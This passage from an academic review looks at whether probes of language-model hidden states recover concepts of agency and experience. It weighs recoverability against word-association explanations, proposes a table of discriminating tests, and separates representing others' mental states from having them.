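A successful probe may be picking up information other than what the researcher intended, so this is also worth checking. In a task about objects that move between boxes, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes identified where the prompt first placed an object (54% to 87% correct) far more accurately than where it ended up (0% to 29%). Similarly, an agency probe could pick up how much agency a physician usually has, even when the sentence is about a physician under anaesthetic.

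### Why recoverability might matter

The best argument for taking recoverability seriously combines several kinds of success. A probe that predicts ratings for new words can't be relying on a memorized list of ratings. Harding makes a related point, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's requirement that a correlation hold for a single reason and not by coincidence. Prediction on new items is the typical sign of such a correlation. If the probe also orders items within a category, the correlation must depend on something finer than category membership.

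Transfer to new kinds of item further narrows the possible reasons why ratings can be recovered. Neu and colleagues' goals axis, fitted only to nouns, correlates weakly with ratings of verbs, and Li's direction from objects to animals also placed humans above objects. Agreement with the model's behaviour would be even stronger evidence. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, which found that a model's predictions were more consistent with a property when a probe could extract that property more easily.

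Some philosophers hold that a state gets its content from its role in the whole system. On that view, a model with no direct experience of physicians would still have much of what a concept of agency requires if it had a state that ranks a physician above a chipmunk, changes with the sentence, and affects which actions the model predicts.

This argument combines evidence from different properties and different models, which weakens it. None of these studies shows that the same direction orders new nouns by goals, carries over to participants in sentences and changes what a model writes about intentions. Armstrong and colleagues' results give reason not to assume that one does. In two of their models, the directions for correct answers to science questions, biology questions and questions about popular misconceptions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below .15. The science direction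 still worked for other factual subjects, but not for misconceptions. Agency might likewise be several directions, one for people's jobs, one for animals and one for the subjects of verbs.

However, two directions with a small cosine can still be related. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of about .02, so a cosine of .1 is larger than chance would explain. Testing whether a direction predicts ratings of the new items is more informative than measuring its angle to another direction.

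### Why word associations might be enough

A sceptic could reply that most of this information can also be recovered from static word vectors. GloVe predicts graded goal ratings for new nouns with a correlation of .80, and few people would say that a fixed table of numbers has a concept of a goal. A noun's category may account for most of that correlation. Ordinary word associations may account for much of the rest, and for the weak transfer to verbs.

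Barenholtz considers static vectors a lower limit on what associations can do. A language model learns from much more text and can track associations in context, so its advantage over static vectors could come from better associations of the same kind. The probes' failure on held-out continents also fits this view, since they should presumably have had some success there if the model had a real map.

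This is a good argument against inferring a concept from a probe's score, but it is less convincing as a claim about what language models lack. If "associations in context" include who did what to whom in a sentence, whether they meant to, and what they will probably do next, then they function as a concept, and calling them associations doesn't show that the model lacks one. To show that, the sceptic has to say in advance what associations can't do.

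Barenholtz suggests tests that set the property against the words, such as items whose described location differs from what their names suggest. For agency, the two views would make different predictions in at least five cases:

| Test | If fixed associations and categories suffice | If the model has a concept of agency |
|---|---|---|
| A fox and a stone swap roles in a story told with the same words | The fox scores higher in both versions | Whichever one makes the plans scores higher |
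| The same person does the same thing on purpose or by accident, in descriptions unlike those in training | The scores don't reliably differ | The score is higher when the act is deliberate |
| A direction fitted to people and animals is applied to companies and robots | The order follows their resemblance to people | The order follows their goals |
| Researchers remove what is specific to goals and keep life and thought | Answers about intentions hardly change | Answers about intentions get worse, and answers about life don't |
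| Researchers correct a wrong agency score | The wrong answer remains | The answer improves |

The first two tests are the easiest to run, since they need only a probe and carefully written sentences. Passing them would rule out fixed associations, but the model might still compute who acts without using the result. The two tests that change the hidden states check whether the model uses this information, and the one that corrects a wrong score also tests for misrepresentation. The test with companies and robots shows whether the information applies beyond familiar cases. A model that passed only some of the tests would have something less than a general concept. For example, it might track intentions in stories about people but rely on resemblance for companies.

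### Ratings of others and states of the model

Passing every test would show that a model represents the agency of the things it reads about, but not that the model itself acts or feels, because the ratings are about physicians, tornadoes and mice. Ladak and colleagues' respondents rated ChatGPT level with a rock, so a probe trained on such ratings should learn to give *ChatGPT* a low score for the capacity for experience, whether or not ChatGPT feels anything. If most texts described language models as suffering, the score would probably be high, even if ChatGPT felt nothing.

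A system can also have a mental capacity without representing the concept of it. A mouse can feel pain, although probably nothing in its brain predicts how people rate the pain of other animals. A chess program can pursue checkmate without representing what a goal is.

Whether a language model pursues goals depends on its behavior and the mechanisms behind it, such as whether it finds another route to the same result when the first one fails. Whether it feels anything is a harder question, and nobody agrees on what evidence would answer it. Barenholtz's conclusion about pain and emotion applies equally to agency. Decoding a state from a model is not evidence that the model has that state, nor is the success of static word vectors evidence that the model lacks it.
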